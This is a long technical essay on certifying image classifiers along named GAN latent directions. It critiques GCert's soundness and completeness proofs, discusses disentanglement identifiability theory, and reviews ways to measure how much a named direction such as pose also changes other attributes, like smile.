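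A coordinate's name may not describe everything the coordinate changes. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues assume that each coordinate controls a single factor, though they don't require the factors to be statistically independent. They state that their method "provides no guarantees about the degree of disentanglement". If the coordinate named "smile" also adds glasses, its interval is still just as valid. Certificates along latent directions should carry the same disclaimer.

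Nobody knows the true code for a real photograph, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues search for a code that reproduces the photograph and treat it as the true one. The guarantee therefore applies to this estimate.

### Factors that vary together in the world

Someone might defend the smiling direction on the grounds that people do smile when they turn towards a friend. If pose and expression vary together in real photographs, perhaps a certificate should cover them together, and a face that turns without changing expression might be less realistic.

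*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons not to combine foot length and body height into a single "size" coordinate, even if the data always show long feet on tall people. First, the correlation may be different in another population, for example at other ages. Second, people can imagine someone's feet growing while their height stays the same, and a good model should be able to represent this. Third, in decisions about people, a correlation with a protected attribute is often what causes unfairness.

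They trained 180 models on rendered scenes in which object size was strongly correlated with viewing angle. Even in the model with the best disentanglement score, two coordinates each mixed size with angle. One mainly followed the correlation, and the other captured smaller departures from it. A certificate along the first coordinate would be very similar to the one for the smiling face.

Whether the defence works depends on the claim. Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *CausalGAN*, distinguish two ways of getting faces with a moustache. Conditioning selects the faces that already have one, which are all men in the training data. Intervening adds a moustache without changing its causes, including the person's sex, so it also gives women with moustaches. Their generator can produce both sets, and the phrase "faces with a moustache" could refer to either.

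"This face at every pose up to 30 degrees, all else fixed" is a claim about an intervention. The intended set includes any effects of turning the head, such as shadows moving on the cheek under a fixed lamp, but not a smile that merely tends to accompany the turn. Even a strong correlation between turning and smiling can't justify the claim, because the claim is explicitly about faces that turn without the smile.

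Because of the correlation, the claim can still hold for a population, as in *the network recognises this person in the photographs people actually take at poses up to 30 degrees*. Unsmiling faces at 30 degrees don't matter to this claim if they never occur in those photographs, but someone has to check that with data.

Even then, a single path covers too few faces. If pose and smile have a very strong correlation of 0.9, the spread of smiles among faces at a given pose is still √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 of the overall spread (assuming a linear relation with even scatter). The certificate has to cover this spread. Suppose that in some collection the smile always stays within 0.2 of 0.02p. A box with u up to 0.2 either way contains all these faces, and the lowest score of the pose-sensitive network is 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3. The certificate is sound and the claim is useful, even though the network fails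 on unsmiling faces beyond 20 degrees. If the owner then connects the network to a security camera, where people turn their heads without smiling, the claim no longer applies.

Factors that are correlated in the data don't have to be entangled in the generator. A generator can reproduce the fact that turned faces often smile and still let someone turn a face without making it smile. Shu and colleagues' definitions still work when factors are correlated, because they vary one part of the code while holding the other fixed. For encoders, *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) finds that forcing the parts of a code to be independent fails when the factors are correlated, even with full labels, and proposes independence conditional on the other factors instead.

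The sentence can also be read as a claim about how this particular person would have looked if she had been facing 30 degrees away. She might have turned because a friend called, and then she would have been smiling. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalises this reasoning, which keeps the causal laws intact and changes the circumstances that led to the event. The paper cites psychological studies in which people switch between this reading and the interventional one depending on context.

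Their numerical example has three variables. X affects Y, both affect Z, and the terms U and V stand for background circumstances:

Y = X + U, Z = X + Y + V.

Suppose X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U = 1 and V = −1, and we want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3. An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X alone, which gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Under backtracking, Y = 3 because the circumstances that produced it were different. If X had been 2, then Z = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If U had been 2, Z would have been 3. If X and U had each been 1.5, Z would have been 3.5. Infinitely many such answers are possible, although the method favors those that stay close to the actual circumstances.

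This is probably the best case for an entangled direction, but it doesn't justify certifying only one direction. The person might have turned because a friend called or because a door slammed, and her expression would be different in each case. A latent direction that always adds 0.02 of smile per degree follows only one of these cases. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, compute such alternatives with deep generative models, by random sampling or optimisation. To support a claim about how this person would have looked, a certificate would have to cover every plausible alternative, and someone would first need a causal model of why people turn their heads.

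## Can it be guaranteed that a direction changes only one factor?

Most studies so far have justified the name of a direction with sample images or an average score. Yuan and colleagues instead give a proof for their framework, GCert, that a latent segment contains every image showing the named change and no others. On this basis, they claim the first sound and complete certification for changes such as opening the eyes, adding rain or switching to another artistic style.

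GCert is partly a reaction to GenProve, which certifies the segment between the codes of two images. Yuan and colleagues object that the images between two orientations of a face may also change the person's gender, and that a segment between a picture and a copy rotated by 30 degrees may include one rotated by 90. Both objections are fair. To avoid these problems, they require two properties:

*Independence:* moving along the direction for one property leaves all other properties unchanged.

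*Continuity:* the property changes gradually, so the segment contains all the intermediate images and only those.

If both conditions held for pose, the certified set would be the intended set, and a proof over the segment would establish the claim about this face at every pose up to 30 degrees.

### How GCert finds its directions

GCert works from the generator's Jacobian at a code z. This is a matrix J with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes as that coordinate changes. For a small step Δz,

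G(z + Δz) − G(z) ≈ JΔz.

SeFa, described earlier, does a similar calculation with the weights of the generator's first layer. J describes the whole generator, but only near z.

1. Find the code z of the photograph and compute J there.
2. Form the matrix JᵀJ, whose entries measure how much the pixel changes from any two latent coordinates overlap. Split it into a matrix R of low rank and a remainder, which GCert treats as noise.
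3. Apply singular value decomposition to R. This gives a set of unit vectors at right angles to one another, in order of how much they change the image.
4. Keep the first r vectors, where r is the rank of R. These are the directions. The remaining vectors supposedly leave the image unchanged.

As with SeFa, a person still has to name the directions. The calculation also starts from one particular latent code, so the directions may differ between faces.

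Yuan and colleagues found about 35 directions for portraits of 256 × 256 pixels, and between two and four for the 32 × 32 photographs of animals and vehicles in the CIFAR10 collection. These counts depend on a setting in step 2, which takes its matrix split from LowRankGAN, an image-editing method that Jiapeng Zhu and colleagues published in 2021. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) varied the setting and found that the estimated rank kept falling until the discarded remainder was more than half the size of the original matrix. So the vectors that "leave the image unchanged" may only be those below a chosen threshold.

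Those leftover vectors matter because GCert uses them to edit one part of a face. It computes directions for the pixels inside a chosen region, and separately finds the vectors that leave all the other pixels unchanged. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix B, and v is a direction for the region, the edit follows

s = BBᵀv,

which is the part of v that doesn't disturb the background. In *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, the region called "eyes" is a rectangle 20 pixels high and 115 wide in a 256 × 256 portrait.

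The projection guarantees only that nothing outside the rectangle changes, and only if the steps are small and the leftover vectors really have no effect. Several factors can still alter the same rectangle. In one of GCert's experiments, the change labelled "eye" means opening or closing the eyes or adding glasses. A rectangle also cannot isolate pose or lighting, because they change the whole face.

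Researchers have since applied the same mathematics to diffusion models. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) takes the Jacobian of the model's prediction of the finished picture from a noisy one, and uses a similar projection to keep the rest of the picture fixed. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) splits the directions for several regions into shared and region-specific parts. Both methods are meant for image editing, where it is enough for an edit to look right in most pictures.

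### What the experiments tested

Yuan and colleagues show sample images for all kinds of change, but they measured independence only for translation, rotation, scaling and shearing because, they explain, the true result of a change to a face or a style is hard to obtain. For each geometric change, they drew the smallest rectangle around the object and checked whether the rectangle's other properties stayed the same while one changed. They couldn't test shearing against scaling or rotation, because shearing itself alters the rectangle's size and angle, but all the other pairs passed.

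They tested continuity by sampling points on segments between, for example, an image and its copy rotated by 30 degrees. In 10,000 checks, no sampled image differed from the endpoint by more than the intended amount. This answers their objection about the stray 90-degree image, at least for the sampled points. But the check can't detect missing angles, so an object that stayed upright along most of the segment and then jumped to 30 degrees would also pass.

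The certification results cover three settings:

- For handwritten digits, GCert used a complete verifier to find how far each of 100 digits could change before the classifier's answer did. The average limit for rotation ranged from 41.1 degrees for the weakest of four classifiers to 90 degrees for the strongest, whose training data included rotated, shifted and rescaled digits. Each analysis took less than four seconds.
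- For face recognition, it bounded the fraction of each segment on which the network gave the same answer about whether two photographs show the same person. Averaged over 100 pairs, the fraction was between 97.6% and 100% for orientation, but only between 60.3% and 69.7% for the eyes.
- For a network that steers a car, an incomplete verifier proved that the decision stayed the same for 96.2% of 500 images under light fog and 61.7% under heavy fog.

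Complete verification therefore appears only for digits under geometric changes. These are also the only changes whose independence anyone measured, and they need a generator least, since a formula can rotate or shift a digit.

For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, the average pixel interval was 0.075 wide with GCert and 0.120 wide with DeepG, an earlier tool that works from the rotation formula. Yuan and colleagues count this apparent gain in precision as an advantage, but the two tools bound different sets of images. DeepG's intervals contain every image that the formula produces, while GCert's contain every image on its latent segment. GCert's intervals would therefore also be narrower if the generator left out some rotated digits.

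### Right angles in latent space

Having directions at right angles doesn't guarantee that a step along one changes only one factor, because that depends on what the generator does with the code. GCert bases its claim of independence on these right angles, which ensure only that a step along one direction doesn't move the code along any other. Shen and colleagues had already found directions in StyleGAN's W space that were almost exactly at right angles, yet moving along one still changed the factor associated with another.

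A generator with two latent coordinates and two pixels shows how the calculation goes wrong. Let the first coordinate be pose and the second smile, and suppose this generator is perfectly disentangled. Pose changes only the first pixel, while smile changes both pixels equally:

J = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], so JᵀJ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]].

The ideal directions are (1, 0) for pose and (0, 1) for smile. The singular vectors are about

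(0.53, 0.85) and (0.85, −0.53).

The first direction turns the head and adds a smile, while the second turns the head and removes one. Pose and smile were separate in the generator, but GCert's calculation returned two directions that each change both.

This happens because singular vectors are at right angles to each other, and so are their effects on the pixels. Here the effects are (1.38, 0.85) and (0.32, −0.53), and multiplying these entry by entry and adding the products gives zero, apart from rounding. The effects of pose and smile are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which aren't at right angles because both factors change the first pixel. On a real face, turning the head and smiling both change the pixels around the mouth, so there is no reason to expect their effects to be at right angles either.

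The calculation finds the right directions when the factors' effects on the pixels are at right angles to each other and differ in size. If pose changed the first pixel by 2 and smile changed the second by 1, the singular vectors would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each changed its pixel by 1, every direction would be equally good, so the calculation would return an arbitrary pair.

Even a correct direction at z may not stay correct. The Jacobian describes an infinitely small step, but the certified segment has a length. Suppose a generator has

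pose = a, smile = 0.001a² + b.

At a = 0, the smile's rate of change along a is zero, so no calculation with the Jacobian at that code can detect a leak. By 30 degrees, the smile has reached 0.9. Take the network from the earlier example, whose score 1 − 0.05p + 2s depends on the pose p and the smile s. Along this segment the score is

1 − 0.05a + 0.002a²,

which never falls below 0.68. The verifier would prove that the network recognises the face at every point, and the network would still fail on every unsmiling face turned more than 20 degrees.

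One could recompute the Jacobian every few degrees and change direction accordingly. The path would then be a chain of segments, which a verifier could handle one at a time. This would reduce the second problem but not the first, because the singular vectors may still mix factors at every step.

### What the continuity penalty rewards

GCert enforces continuity by adding a penalty to the generator's training. In each round, training picks two random codes z₀ and z₁ and a point z between them, a fraction η of the way from z₀ to z₁. The penalty that Yuan and colleagues print is

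‖ηG(z₁) − G(z) − (1 − η)G(z₀)‖.

The second minus sign looks like a mistake. At η = 0, the intermediate code z equals z₀, so the penalty is ‖−2G(z₀)‖, which a generator can avoid only by always setting every pixel to zero. Such an image is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and uniform grey if they run from −1 to 1. The code in *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* has the same minus sign, so this isn't just a misprint in the paper. The ordinary GAN loss discourages blank images, which may be why the trained generators still produce recognisable images.

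With a plus sign, the penalty compares G(z) with a weighted average of the two end images:

‖ηG(z₁) + (1 − η)G(z₀) − G(z)‖.

Yuan and colleagues probably intended this. They define continuity using an unspecified distance between the meanings of images, but the code measures the difference between pixels. Under that measure, the ideal intermediate image is a cross-fade.

The corrected penalty can be lower for the average of two images than for the correct image between them. For example, a bright dot might move from left to right across a row of three pixels, from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Halfway along, the image should be (0, 1, 0), but the average of the two end images is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows two faint dots. The penalty, measured as a mean squared difference, is 0.5 for the correct image and 0 for the average. For a turning head, the penalty would be lower for a double exposure of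 the left-facing and right-facing portraits than for a face looking straight ahead. Mirman and colleagues rejected the same average when they explained why a convex set is a poor description of a turning head.

The GAN's discriminator should reject double exposures, so training has to compromise between satisfying the discriminator and reducing the penalty. This weakens the argument that training on the penalty gives the segment the right contents. It doesn't make a certificate false, because the verifier proves a property of whatever generator training produced.

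### The proofs of soundness and completeness

Yuan and colleagues call a segment sound if it contains every changed image, and complete if it contains only changed images. They show that the whole certification is sound if both the verifier and the segment are sound, and that the same holds for completeness. This division is helpful because existing verifiers already meet the condition on the verifier, so the guarantee depends on the segment.

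Both proofs about the segment rely on continuity, which they define as

(1/C) · d(z, z′) ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · d(z, z′),

where d is the distance between two codes, D is the distance between their images, and C is a constant. The right side prevents sudden jumps. The left side requires different codes to give noticeably different images.

Yuan and colleagues try to prove this in the extended version of the paper by arguing that the training penalty keeps the norm of J between a lower and an upper limit. A generator made of linear and ReLU layers has some upper limit even without a penalty, although it may be very large. The lower limit is not enough, because the norm of J measures only the largest factor by which J stretches any direction, not the smallest. If J = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], the norm is 1, but moving along the second coordinate leaves the image unchanged, so the left side fails for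 every C.

GCert's method for independence assumes that directions with no effect exist, since it uses the vectors that leave the background unchanged and, for the whole image, sets aside all the vectors after the first r. This assumption contradicts GCert's definition of continuity. Yuan and colleagues estimated C from 10,000 inputs and got values between 2 and 5, but this sample could easily miss the problem because random codes would rarely differ only along a direction with no effect.

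Even if continuity does hold, the proof of soundness contains an invalid step. It relies on the claim that if the segment missed a changed image, two different codes would have to produce the same image, which continuity forbids. But the missing image could come from a single code off the segment, or from no code at all.

The generator from the smiling example makes this concrete:

pose = a, smile = 0.02a + b.

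The generator's two latent coordinates, a and b, are at right angles. When images are measured by pose and smile, the generator satisfies continuity with C ≈ 1.01, which is almost perfect. However, the segment along a misses every unsmiling face except the first. Each missed face has its own code, with b = −0.02a, and no two codes produce the same image.

The proof of completeness fails on the same generator. The proof relies on the claim that an unwanted image on the segment would cause a sudden jump nearby. Here the smile grows by 0.02 for every degree, so every image after the first is unwanted, without any sudden jump.

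GCert formally defines a changed image as G(z + δs), where s is the direction and δ is the step size. Under this definition, the segment contains exactly the changed images by definition. But the certificate then covers whatever changes s produces, and calling the direction "eyes" or "orientation" adds a claim that the definition doesn't support.

### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

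A better calculation than GCert's might improve the results on these examples. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can, in general, find disentangled factors from unlabelled images without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

The simplest case is a rotation, which Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, also use to explain the problem. Let z₁ be pose and z₂ smile, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Plotted as points, the codes form a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

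u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

A round cloud looks the same after a rotation, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal numbers. A second generator can take (u₁, u₂), undo the rotation, and pass the result to the first generator. The two generators produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies, but a step of 1 along u₁ in the second generator raises both pose and smile by 0.71.

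Neither a GAN discriminator nor any measure of how well a model fits the photographs can score the first generator higher than the second. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, so more photographs wouldn't help.

The general theorem applies to any code with two or more independent coordinates, whether or not they are normally distributed. Infinitely many invertible transformations keep the code's distribution the same while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. The data would look the same if the transformed coordinates were the true factors, so a method that finds the true factors in one case must be wrong in the other. The proof covers only codes with independent coordinates, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) expects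 a similar result for others.

GCert finds the same changes to the image even if the latent space is rotated, because the singular vectors rotate with it. It can do this because it assumes that separate factors change the pixels in perpendicular directions, an assumption that doesn't come from the distribution of images. The theorem allows for such assumptions, and Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But the assumption has to be true of the factors in question, and it probably isn't for pose and smile.

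A person who watches what a slider changes and labels it "pose" also supplies information that the images lack. This information helps in choosing among the available directions, but if every direction mixes several factors, the person can only choose the least mixed one.

### The experiment with 12,000 models

The theorem leaves open whether ordinary training finds good factors in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six kinds of VAE, each with a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained each kind at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven data sets of small pictures of shapes, cars and toys, for a total of 12,600 models. They knew the true factors for every picture, so they could score each model.

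On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A good run with a poor setting often beat a bad run with a good one. Training such a model twice with the same settings may therefore produce one direction that is safe to certify along and one that isn't.

Recognising the good runs would be enough, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to do so without labels. Quantities measured during training, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. The researchers also tried choosing settings on one data set, where labels were available, and using them on another. The chosen model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, compared with about half by chance. When the scoring method also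 changed, the figure was 54.9%.

Checking that the latent coordinates are uncorrelated is not a safe test either. Most of the methods made the coordinates of randomly drawn codes uncorrelated, but people normally use the encoder's average code for each image. For most methods, the coordinates of these average codes became more correlated as the penalty grew stronger.

These pictures are much simpler than portraits, and the experiment covers VAEs rather than StyleGAN, so it provides little evidence about how good a typical pose direction is. But the practical conclusion still applies to certificates. Someone who trains a generator without labels will need labels, or something like them, to find out whether the direction is good.

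### Labels, pairs and comparisons

Shu and colleagues worked out which kinds of extra information guarantee consistency (other coordinates don't affect the pose) and which guarantee restrictiveness (the pose coordinate affects nothing else). In each case, the generator must reproduce the extra information as well as the images. For example, it must produce pairs of images with the same distribution as the real pairs.

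| Extra information | Example | Guarantee for the pose coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for pose | Each photograph comes with its angle | Consistency |
| Pairs that share the pose | Two people photographed at the same angle | Consistency |
| Ranked pairs | Someone says which of two heads is turned further right | Consistency |
| Pairs that share everything except the pose | One person at two angles with the same expression and light | Restrictiveness |

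The last row gives the property needed to say that "only pose changes". In the real pairs, the expression is always the same in both pictures. The generator makes a pair by keeping all other coordinates fixed and drawing two values for the pose coordinate. If its pairs have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the expression must also be the same in both generated pictures, so the pose coordinate can't change the expression.

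Pose labels guarantee only consistency, so the pose coordinate could still add a smile. Smile labels would prevent this by making the smile depend only on the smile coordinate. To protect a pose certificate from a particular kind of leakage, one would therefore label the factor that might leak.

Shu and colleagues show that the whole latent space is disentangled if every factor is consistent with its own coordinate. These factors include hair, background, make-up and anything else that can vary in a photograph, so if only pose and smile are labelled, the pose coordinate can still change the hair. Using pairs of photographs avoids the need to list every factor, because two photographs of the same person in the same room share their hair and background even if those factors are not labelled.

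Their guarantees depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that every factor can be read exactly from the image, but half of the mouth is hidden in a full profile, and a slight smile may be only a few pixels in a 64 × 64 picture. The second is that the generator matches the real distribution exactly, which no finite amount of training achieves.

A small mismatch between generated and real pairs has a limited effect on average. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most 1 percentage point between the two. Real pairs never change expression, so at most 1% of generated pairs do. This bound applies to generated pairs as a whole, and the face in a particular certificate could still be among the 1%. There is also no practical way to establish such a bound for a distribution over photographs. Training a discriminator that fails to separate the pairs doesn't establish it, because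 the discriminator may be weak.

Real pairs of photographs are imperfect too, because a person who turns her head for the second photograph will probably also move her lips a little. A generator that reproduced these pairs perfectly would learn that movement, so the guarantee would allow about as much change in expression as the photographs contain.

Such pairs can also test a finished system. Shu and colleagues define matching properties for encoders that can be checked using only real pairs, without numerical labels. This suits AuditAI, whose certificates cover the photographs that the encoder places in the latent box. Encoding two photographs of one person at different angles shows how far the coordinates other than angle move.

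### Groups of images with different statistics

Sometimes the extra information is only a group label for each image, such as the camera that took it or its position in a video. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) showed that such a label can be enough to recover independent sources from mixed data. The method trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and label from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. Khemakhem and colleagues extended the approach to VAEs.

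The model assumes that the latent coordinates are independent within each group, but that their distributions differ between groups. The earlier example of the 45-degree rotation shows why this helps. Suppose that pose and smile both have variance 1 in passport photographs, while in holiday photographs the variance of pose is 4 and that of smile is still 1.

The rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂ are independent in the passport group, as before. In the holiday group, their covariance is

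(1 − 4)/2 = −1.5,

so they aren't independent. The model requires independence in every group, and this rules out the rotated version.

The guarantee depends on how the groups differ. Suppose both variances are 1 in both groups, but the average pose in the holiday photographs is 2 instead of 0. Each group is still a round cloud, but the second is in a different place. Rotating the axes moves its centre and leaves the coordinates independent, so the data don't rule out the rotated version. Khemakhem and colleagues accordingly get a weaker result when only the averages change, because the recovered coordinates may still be linear mixtures of the true ones.

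With enough variation between groups, each recovered coordinate matches one true coordinate, so none mixes two factors. The order and scale of the coordinates may differ from the true ones, which Khemakhem and colleagues note often doesn't matter. For a certificate, though, someone still has to name the coordinates and convert the scale to degrees.

The result, called identifiability, needs several assumptions. The data must come from a model of the assumed form. Different codes must give different images (before any added noise), so two latent coordinates can't have the same effect on the image. Pose and smile must also be independent within each group. If people in holiday photographs tend to smile as they turn towards a friend, the true factors violate the model, and training will move towards some other pair of coordinates that fits the model better, which could well be mixtures of pose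 and smile.

The theorem recovers whichever variables are independent in the assumed model, and these may not match the factors that people name separately. For pictures of people, the variables might be "formal or casual occasion" and "distance from the camera", each of which would change several of those factors.

### Finite networks

All these results describe a model that fits the true distribution perfectly. Khemakhem and colleagues tested their model on synthetic data with known latent coordinates. After training, it came close to recovering those coordinates, while an ordinary VAE didn't. With finite data and finite training, no one can expect more than a close match. None of the theorems bounds how much the smile changes along the pose coordinate of a particular trained network.

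A proof over f(G(z)) holds exactly for one trained network, but if the direction only approximately isolates pose, any conclusion about pose is also approximate.

An exact guarantee is possible when the generator is built to separate the factors rather than trained to, as in a 3D face model with an ordinary renderer. But a trained network added to make the rendered heads look realistic could change the expression. The braking generator that takes the sun's altitude as an input has a weaker form of the guarantee.

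## How much do named directions change other factors in practice?

No theorem limits the leakage of a particular trained generator, so researchers have to measure it. Some run attribute networks on images before and after an edit, others score a whole latent space at once, and a few pay people to inspect the images.

### Scoring images before and after an edit

The re-scoring that Shen and colleagues used for InterFaceGAN makes methods hard to compare, because a direction that barely changes its own factor will usually leak little too. Wu and colleagues fix the size of the intended change instead. For an attribute such as grey hair, their measure, Attribute Dependency, works like this:

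1. Generate 500,000 faces, run attribute networks for 31 attributes on each, and compute the standard deviation of each raw score.
2. Pick faces with little or no grey hair.
3. Move each code along the direction until the grey-hair score has changed by a set amount, up to one standard deviation.
4. Divide the change in every other score by that score's standard deviation.
5. Average these changes over attributes and images to get "mean-AD", or take the largest change in each image and average those to get "max-AD".

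Suppose an edit changes the age score by 0.6 standard deviations, the glasses score by 0.3, and the other 28 untargeted scores not at all. The mean change over the 30 untargeted attributes is only 0.9/30 = 0.03, even though the largest change is 0.6 and the person looks older.

Wu and colleagues compared single StyleSpace channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN directions for gender, grey hair and lipstick. The single channels had the lowest mean-AD at every step size, and also lower max-AD. The difference is also visible in the sample images, where InterFaceGAN's grey-hair direction adds wrinkles and GANSpace's lipstick direction changes how light the face is.

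As a control, they also regenerated each face from the same code with different StyleGAN noise, which alters only fine details of hair, skin and background. The attribute scores still changed slightly, so when a direction appears to change another attribute by a similar amount, the change may be only noise in the attribute networks.

The main limitation for a certificate about pose or lighting is that the attributes come from the CelebA labels, which include neither factor. The low scores for grey hair are therefore no evidence that a pose direction leaves other factors unchanged. An edit could also turn the head without affecting its Attribute Dependency, unless the turn changed one of the other scores.

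### Scoring a whole latent space

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed a set of three scores in 2018, usually known as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The method trains a model to predict each factor from the latent coordinates, and records how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction. The result is a matrix of importances, such as this one:

| | Pose | Smile | Hair length | Age |
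|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordinate 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Disentanglement* measures whether each coordinate serves a single factor. Dividing the first row by its sum gives (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0). The entropy of these shares, with logarithms to base 4, is 0.41. (It would be 0 if all the importance fell on one factor and 1 if it were spread evenly over all four.) Coordinate 1 therefore scores 1 − 0.41 = 0.59, and the others score 1. The overall score, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* describes it, weights each coordinate by its share of the total importance. Coordinate 1 has a third of the total, so the result is

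0.59/3 + 2/3 = 0.86.

*Completeness* does the same for columns, to measure whether each factor depends on a single coordinate. The smile column scores 0.54 and the others 1, for an average of 0.89. *Informativeness* measures how accurately the coordinates predict the factors. It depends on the prediction model as well as the latent space, because a model with too little capacity will miss some of the information, as *DCI-ES* (2022) points out.

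In this example, coordinate 1 is the one that somebody would name "pose" and certify along. It provides a third of the importance for predicting smiles, but the space as a whole still gets 0.86 for disentanglement. That is higher than the score of any StyleGAN2 space that Wu and colleagues measured:

| Latent space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
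| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Wu and colleagues labeled faces with attribute networks and, for each attribute, kept only the 2% with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest. In a separate comparison with W+, they generated faces by giving each layer a different random w. These faces looked less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use. W+ scored 0.54 for disentanglement, and S scored 0.63, down from 0.75 with the same generator. The score clearly depends on the choice of images and attributes as well as the latent space.

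The disentanglement score also concerns single coordinates, whereas most named directions combine many. In the earlier example of a generator with axes rotated by 45 degrees, each of the two coordinates affects pose and smile equally, so the score is 0. Yet raising u₁ and lowering u₂ by the same amount changes only the pose. The low score for W therefore means that a direction that changes only the pose is unlikely to be one of the 512 axes, but W could still contain such a direction.

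The entropy formula also gives a coordinate a lower score when its remaining importance is spread over several factors than when it is all on one. For example, a coordinate with 80% of its importance on pose and 20% on smile scores 0.64, while one that spreads the 20% evenly over smile, hair and age scores 0.48. But if the classifier is sensitive to smiles, a certificate along the first coordinate is probably worse. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that a coordinate should score highly if it reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly, and constructs a case of this kind that scores only 0.6.

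### Asking people what changed

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, measured leakage with human annotators, because they needed to know whether a gender classifier makes more mistakes when one attribute of a face changes. Their series of matched images, which they call transects, come from StyleGAN2:

1. Generate 5,000 faces and have people rate gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and smile.
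2. Fit a linear model for each attribute to get its direction in the style space.
3. Adjust each direction so that it is at right angles to the original directions of all the other attributes. Before this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
4. Move a random code to a point where the chosen attributes are neutral, and step away from it along the adjusted directions.
5. Have people rate all the new images as well.

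The main experiment used 1,000 transects, each containing eight versions of a face, one for every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each attribute of each image. This took about 520,000 ratings and ten hours, and cost a little over $6,000 at 1.2 cents per rating. The project used human ratings instead of attribute networks because any correlations such a network had learned would get into the directions.

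The annotators found that the generator didn't always make the intended change. In one transect, they labelled a face male that the generator was supposed to have made female. The generator also made unintended changes. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, possibly because long-haired men in the training photographs tend to have facial hair. Making a dark-skinned man look female tended to add earrings. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the earrings only after collecting the ratings, so they had no data on them.

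These leaks matter for the conclusion about the classifier. An earlier study tested three commercial systems on portraits of members of parliament and found by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers and saw the same pattern on those portraits. But hair length and skin colour are correlated in that collection, and very few of its light-skinned women have short hair. On the transects, changing the skin tone had no consistent effect on errors, while shortening the hair led to more errors on women.

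They then corrected for the remaining leakage by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's error from the attributes annotators saw in each image, rather than those the generator was meant to produce. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. The transects therefore suggest collecting more photographs of long-haired men and short-haired women of every skin colour, rather than more of dark-skinned women, as the portraits suggest.

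The beards show why a correction is necessary. In the uncorrected comparison, hair length made almost no difference to errors on men, and Balakrishnan and colleagues think the added beards are a likely reason. Suppose longer hair raises the error rate on men by 10 percentage points, a beard lowers it by 10, and the edit always adds both. The error rate then stays the same, and hair length appears to have no effect. A regression can separate the two effects as long as some long-haired men in the data have no beard. A verifier that checks only the same direction can't separate them, because hair length and beard always change together along it. It could prove that the classifier is right at every hair length and miss the errors that longer hair causes without a beard, just as the smile in the earlier example hid a failure on turned heads.

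Regression can't correct for the earrings, because nobody rated them. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that a classifier might use the earrings to do unusually well on dark-skinned women, the group in dispute. The result for skin colour is therefore less secure than the result for hair length, and it applies only to their two classifiers. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the approach from gender classification to face recognition, and also combines generated faces with human checks.

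The ratings here did not include pose or lighting either. People could rate both, and they could rate the smile in images along a pose direction. But they would probably miss small changes in a single image, because the ratings of one image typically had a standard deviation of about a tenth of the scale.

### A head that smiles from some angles

The beard example suggests that changing one attribute also changes another when the two are correlated in the generator's training photographs. The StyleSpace results suggest the same. For each of 26 attributes, Wu and colleagues looked for a single channel that changes only that attribute, and they found one for 16. The other ten attributes appeared to be correlated with something else in the training photographs, such as high cheekbones with smiling.

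Camera angle is also correlated with smiling in FFHQ, the portrait dataset used to train most of these face generators. In *Efficient Geometry-aware 3D Generative Adversarial Networks*, Chan, Lin and colleagues (2021) had to address this correlation when building EG3D, a generator that first produces a three-dimensional representation of a head and then renders it from a chosen camera position. Turning the head should therefore change the viewing angle but not the expression.

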